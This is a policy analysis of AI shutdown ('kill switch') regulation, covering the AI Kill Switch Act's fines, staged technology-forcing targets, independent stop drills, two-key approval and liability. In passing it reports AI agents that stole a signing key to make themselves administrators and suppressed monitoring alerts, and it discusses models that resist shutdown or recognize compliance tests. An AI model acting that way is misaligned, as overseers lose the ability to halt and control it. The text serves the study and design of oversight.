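Assigning auditors works only if there are enough of them. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (August 2025), from an association of AI companies, noted that few organizations could do rigorous assessments and that they lacked common technical standards. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reports that a bipartisan House bill would have the Commerce Department accredit auditors. Accreditation doesn't train new auditors, however. The shortage may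 affect stop drills less than other assessments. Judging whether a model is deceptive takes rare expertise, but many engineers who run large data centers could learn to count jobs, check power records and time a halt.

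## What would make an AI stop rule force better technology?

Even a good test of an AI stop changes what a company does only if failing it costs more than fixing the problem. The AI Kill Switch Act's ordinary fine is at most $2 million a day, or $730 million for a year-long violation. The maximum for violating an emergency order is $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. Those sums would ruin some companies, but others could easily absorb the ordinary fine.

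### What the fines are worth

Anthropic filed a prospectus for its share offering on 26 October 2026. Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives its revenue as $4.585 billion in 2025 and $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. American securities rules require the annual figures in such a filing to be audited, but not the half-year figures. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* puts second-quarter revenue at $11.56 billion, or about $46 billion a year at that pace.

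| Company | Yearly revenue | $730 million as a share | $7.3 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at the bill's revenue threshold | $500 million | 146% | 1,460% |
| Anthropic in 2025 | $4.6 billion | 16% | 159% |
| Anthropic at its pace of April to June 2026 | $46 billion | 1.6% | 16% |

At its second-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $730 million in less than six days, while a company at the threshold would need almost a year and a half.

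The larger fine has a different weakness, because on its own it gives a large developer little reason to stop. If an order required Anthropic to stop all its models, obeying would cost it about $127 million a day in revenue, more than six times the maximum fine for refusing. Anthropic did obey the Commerce Department in June, however, and the bill also lets the Secretary of Homeland Security refer a violation to the Attorney General, who could ask a court for an order that few companies would defy.

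Suppose a later rule under the Act required a stop that works even when the system resists it. In the earlier made-up example of one firm and one regulator, research cost $200 million and had an even chance of success, and complying cost another $300 million. At those costs, research is worth funding only if the firm expects waiting to cost more than $700 million. If the penalty is $730 million, the firm has to be at least 96% sure that the government will impose all of it.

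A 10% chance of paying $7.3 billion would be enough, but that fine applies only after an incident and an order, and it grows with each day of delay. A company that finished a stop ten days late would owe at most $200 million.

A small provision in the House of Representatives' version of the bill strengthens the incentive to do research. It requires the Secretary to consider a company's good-faith efforts and whether it reported the violation itself. If a company that tried and failed paid half the penalty of one that never tried, research would be worth its cost at a 64% chance of enforcement, instead of 96%.

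### Would a government punish a leading laboratory?

The June order showed that the government will act against a leading American laboratory, but it was a poor model for enforcing a standard. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the Commerce Department's letter standardless. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of proportionate remedies and of a standard way to evaluate security risks.

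The controls ended after 18 days. Anthropic cooperated with the government and did not go to court, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Rozenshtein thought the government also wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could weaken confidence in the American AI industry. The research organization CEPA argues that the shutdown hurt people defending computer networks while Chinese competitors gained ground. A threat to close a leading laboratory for a year is therefore about as believable as the threat to close General Motors was in 1970. The threat of a fine is more believable because the models would keep running.

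Erratic enforcement also weakens the incentive to invest. Suppose a company that has complied still faces a chance f of paying the same penalty, because officials dislike it or misjudge the danger. With C as the cost of research, s its chance of success, e the chance of enforcement against a company that hasn't complied, L the penalty and K the cost of complying, research pays only when

C < s((e − f)L − K)

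If e is 0.5 and f is 0.2, the penalty motivates research no better than one that the government imposes on 30% of the guilty and none of the innocent. In June, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that he expected such standoffs to recur every few weeks and that this style of regulation has a "chilling effect" on research.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes the Kill Switch Act partly because of China. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he points out that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems. The magazine itself blames years of approvals and paperwork for holding back American commercial drones while China came to dominate the market. But a stop rule enforced through fines wouldn't make companies wait for approval before selling anything. The $500 million in the example is also small by the industry's standards,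 at less than 0.1% of Anthropic's roughly $637 billion in computing contracts. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States can regulate AI at home without stifling competition, as China and European countries do.

California depends on the industry even more. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), AI companies helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, and half of its $366 billion in AI-related venture capital this year was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The state's attorney general still sued OpenAI. Public opinion may make such action easier. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which half of American adults said AI development should pause.

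### Who could do what the catalyst makers did?

Catalyst makers told the EPA that carmakers could do more than they admitted. In the earlier two-firm example, waiting cost more than research once an outsider had about a one-in-three chance of solving the problem. In AI, three groups could be that outsider.

Cloud companies are best placed to build a stop, because they run the machines and could make it work underneath the developer's own software. They are also hard for a developer to punish. Chrysler dropped Engelhard after Engelhard testified, but Anthropic could hardly drop its cloud suppliers. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic has sometimes wanted more computing than they would sell it.

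The cloud companies have mixed motives, however. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic. A cloud company would lose marketplace sales if it halted one of Anthropic's models, although Anthropic's contracts can require Anthropic to pay for computing it doesn't use. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, was reportedly the partner that showed the government how to get around Fable 5's safeguards. This is the closest AI has come to an equivalent of Engelhard's testimony. A regulator should listen to such a company but hold the company's own models to the same standard.

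Chipmakers have less reason to help. Nvidia has argued against kill switches in chips, and it would share the blame if a switch failed. Specialist firms resemble the catalyst makers most, since a firm that sells only stopping tools gains whenever the rules get stricter. But Engelhard could buy a car to test its converter, while a small software firm can't test its tools on a leading developer's systems without that developer's permission. A stop rule could solve this by requiring large developers to let qualified suppliers run trials on their systems.

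### A measured target

The rule needs a numerical target that companies can't yet meet, such as halting 99% of running copies within ten minutes while the system tries to prevent the shutdown. Without such a target, a developer can comply using the shutdown tools it already has. Developers have reason to take resistance seriously, since Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns of models that might try to "resist shutdown".

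A numerical target also has drawbacks. Officials may choose one that is impossible to meet, and engineers will concentrate on whatever the test measures. A rule that measured only how fast a system halts would have missed OpenAI's slow response to its alerts, so the target also has to cover the time between an alert and a decision.

Thierer warns that a mandate could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the government's requirement and stopping there instead of competing to be safer. This is a strong objection to a rule that codifies what companies already do, and it would apply to the "baseline standards" that the Governor of California wants the state to set if they turn out to do that. A technology-forcing target avoids the problem at first because companies haven't reached it yet, but they may well stop improving once they do.

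Publishing each company's results would help, since customers could then prefer the developer with the best stop. They have nothing to compare now, so there is little competition over stops that a mandate could weaken.

### Dates and delays

A rule with staged deadlines can require what is possible now while giving inventors time to develop the rest. The first stage would also produce data that nobody has yet. Developers can rewrite software faster than carmakers can rebuild factories, so the stages could be closer together than they were for emissions. However, the public must live with weaker requirements until the final stage, and developers may release several generations of models before then. Each target should therefore apply to every model running on the day it takes effect.

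The legislature should set the deadlines, because regulators who can move a deadline hear constant arguments for moving it. But the rule needs a clause that lets the regulator delay a deadline if the research fails. The regulator should first have to find that the company made a serious effort, that no supplier offered a workable stop, and that temporary restrictions would keep the danger low. Each company should get only one delay, of one year.

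The regulator should judge whether the target is technically feasible, using evidence from suppliers and independent researchers as well as from the developers. Requiring a finding that no rival had met the target would reward developers for waiting together or hiding a success. Officials would have to forecast feasibility, as Ruckelshaus did in 1972, and they would sometimes be wrong.

### Tests that include the attacker

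Examiners whom the company doesn't choose should run the tests, because the company holds most of the evidence and can make an easy drill look hard. The main drawbacks are the examiners' fees, the interruptions, and the risk that an examiner leaks details of the stop. People inside the company can also reveal things that a drill misses. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's advisers want to extend protection for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees.

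A stop mechanism is a target for attackers, because anyone who takes control of it can switch off the AI systems of hospitals and banks. According to Reason, Congress abandoned a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch partly because it could have become a single point of failure. The same fear appears in the title of a 2026 Washington Examiner opinion piece, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*. The fear is reasonable, because the July agents stole a signing key and used it to make themselves administrators.

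Much of the danger depends on how the stop controls are designed. Each developer can keep its own controls, so there is no national button to steal, and officials can send an order to people instead of a machine. The developer can also require two employees, each with a separate key, to approve a full stop.

Two-person approval slows an honest stop, but spare key holders can make up for this. Suppose each key holder has a 90% chance of responding within ten minutes, independently of the others. If only two people hold keys, both respond in time in 81% of emergencies. If any two of four will do, the figure is

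1 − 0.1⁴ − 4 × 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.9963

or 99.6%. An attacker still has to steal two keys, though there are now four to choose from. Examiners should test this side of the stop as well, by trying to trigger it without permission.

### Fines that grow, and a reward for being first

A fine fixed in dollars soon becomes trivial in an industry growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, so a fine equal to 10% of its revenue in the first period would have been only 0.7% in the second. In the example, a company that sees a 50% chance of enforcement does the research only if the penalty exceeds $1.4 billion, or 3% of Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. At a 25% chance, the penalty has to exceed 6% of that revenue.

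A fine based on a percentage of revenue has drawbacks too. For a company like Google, which earns most of its money outside AI, 6% of total revenue would be enormous, while 6% of AI revenue would encourage it to classify that revenue as something else. A laboratory with a dangerous model and no customers would pay nothing, so the fine needs a minimum based on spending on computing. A small developer with $500 million in revenue would face a fine of only $30 million, too little to make it fund its own research. It would probably buy a stop from another company, as Chrysler bought converters, which works if one is for sale.

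The first developer to succeed also needs protection if the government is tempted to relax the rule late, as Leventhal warned. The government can instead charge slower companies for each month they are late, with the charge high enough to cancel what they saved by not complying.

American law already does something similar for truck engines. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA charge manufacturers of heavy engines a fee for each engine that misses a standard, so that they gain no advantage over manufacturers that comply. In 2012 the EPA hurriedly set such a fee for the engine maker Navistar. Competitors that had already met the limit sued, and a federal appeals court struck the rule down because the EPA had skipped public comment. Regulators would therefore do better to set such fees before anyone needs them.

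The government should also promise the first company that its success won't bring the next deadline forward. This weakens the ratchet effect, but the public may wait longer for something that one company can already do. If the company patents its stop mechanism, it should have to license it at a reasonable price, and it should tell the regulator about any patents before the rule is final. After California set its petrol standards, Unocal demanded royalties from other refiners under a patent it hadn't disclosed to the regulator.

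### Rules that keep up

Bhargava, an emerging-technology lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, says that AI evolves much faster than legislation, which is a serious objection to a rule that requires a particular device. A time limit for stopping a system goes out of date more slowly, because it makes sense for almost any system that runs on computers. The tests for compliance will go out of date fastest, particularly if models learn to recognize them.

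The legislature could set the targets and let the regulator update the tests every year. The targets could have a full review every three years and stay in force until new ones replace them. Reviews give companies regular chances to lobby, as California's reviews of its electric car rules did. But without reviews, once every company had met the targets, the rule would only codify what they already do.

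### An example in three stages

The table applies these ideas to large developers. Its numbers are only illustrations, and the dates run from the final rule.

| | Stage one | Stage two | Stage three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts after | 6 months | 18 months | 4 years |
| Time to halt | 95% of running copies within an hour, the rest within a day | 99% within ten minutes, the rest within an hour | As in stage two, while the system tries to prevent it |
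| Response to a serious alert | Pause within an hour unless staff show it is false | Pause within ten minutes unless staff show it is false | Automatic pause |
| Dependent services | A tested fallback for critical users | 99% of simple requests move to a fallback | 99% of unfinished agent tasks end in a state that a person can resume or undo |
| Independent test | Four unannounced drills a year | At most one failure in 473 small drills, plus two large drills | No escape in 299 varied attempts inside a sealed environment, plus proof that no copies remain elsewhere |
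| Possible delay | None | None | One year, with findings |
| Maximum yearly fine | 1% of revenue | 3% of revenue | 6% of revenue |

Stage one mostly codifies existing practice, and its one-hour pause matches OpenAI's stated aim. It would still have applied to the June alert that OpenAI's on-call staff let pass. Stage two is technology-based for halting but probably technology-forcing for very fast responses. Staff who have only ten minutes to judge an alert will often pause harmless work, so developers would need more accurate monitors to keep those interruptions tolerable.

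Stage three is technology-forcing, and it may be impossible to meet. If a developer still cannot meet it after a year's delay, it could pay the fine or keep its most capable agents in a data center with no outside connection until it can show that they stop. Isolating the agents would hurt the developer's sales, but a government could impose this much more easily than a shutdown.

The standard can cover only copies that the developer or its cloud partners run, so a developer could escape it by releasing a model's weights. The standard would need a companion rule that limits such releases for the most capable models.

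### Misuse by the government

Thierer calls a mandated off switch for any communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". After the June order, his institute, R Street, asked whether the government could now switch off an American laboratory's models whenever anyone reported a vulnerability.

The government issued the June order without a kill switch law, so it can already do much of this. But better stops could make abuse easier. Cutting off every Fable 5 customer was conspicuous and angered many people. Suspending one newspaper's account would take little effort and might go unnoticed. The Kill Switch Act would require the ability to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of violating the law, or even the company's terms of service.

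The legislature could require companies to have a stop without giving the government the power to order one, and still get the research. If it also grants that power, an order should rest on published criteria and an independent assessment, and should expire within days unless a judge extends it. The Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for orders, and a company's request for reconsideration fails automatically if the Secretary doesn't respond within five days. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, but with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

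These safeguards take time, which could matter in an emergency, but faster reporting would recover some of that time. The bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, while California's advisers recommend 48 hours, or 24 hours when a catastrophe is imminent, according to Al Bayan.

### Liability

A legislature could make developers pay for the harm they cause instead of regulating the technology. Officials then don't have to guess what is feasible, and a company can choose the cheapest way to prevent harm, which may not be a stop.

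California is trying a version of this. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack, alleging that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he calls the company a "public nuisance" and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. His office argues in the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from unsafe experiments. Economists make the same argument for regulating pollution. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

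A settlement in the case could require stop drills and outside tests, much as the 1998 settlements with engine makers paid for new ways to measure exhaust on the road. But those settlements covered 95% of the market, while this one would bind only one company.

Liability works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, so it would be worth spending almost that much to remove the risk. But if the company could pay at most $150 billion, its own expected loss is only $150 million. Insurance may not make up the difference. According to Franzen, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that losses from a severe enough incident could exceed what the insurance industry can cover.

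Lawsuits can also discourage developers from disclosing problems. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less. Bhargava points out that victims will often struggle to prove causation, because the developer's model, the customer's data and the customer's supervision may all have contributed to the harm. Still, liability covers harms that no rule-writer thought of, so it makes sense to keep it alongside a stop standard.

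### Research money, prizes and purchasing

With public funding, a weaker threat of a penalty can be enough to make a company do the research. If the government paid half of the $200 million for research in the example, the company would do the work if it faced at least a 68% chance of a $730 million penalty, down from 96%. Taxpayers may reasonably object to subsidizing a company like Anthropic, which had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. The money would do more good if it went to universities and specialist firms that publish their results, or to a shared data center where they could test stops on open-weight models. But research alone doesn't put a stop into use, as the makers of catalytic converters found before 1970.

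The government pays a prize only if somebody succeeds. In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross a long desert course, and the best entry travelled about seven miles. The agency doubled the prize the next year, and five vehicles finished. In the example, if the company put the chance of the $730 million penalty at 50%, a prize would have to exceed $335 million to make the research worthwhile. Smaller teams with lower costs might compete for less. A prize for AI stop technology would be harder to judge than a race, because a team could train its model to cooperate with the judges' test.

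The government can also refuse to buy AI systems that it can't reliably stop. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends certifying autonomous weapons before the Pentagon awards a contract, so that officials can review the design choices first. Some companies already ask AI vendors for the equivalent of a kill switch in their contracts, according to Bhargava. Purchasing requirements can take effect sooner than legislation, and unlike research grants, they give specialist suppliers paying customers.

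But buyers mostly want to be able to stop the systems they use. A bank has little reason to pay for a stop that would protect a stranger from an agent in the developer's own laboratory, where the July attack began. The government could demand that protection for the public by buying only from developers whose internal systems also pass independent stop tests. It would need to apply the same test to every bidder, or a developer that lost a contract could fairly suspect that the decision was political.
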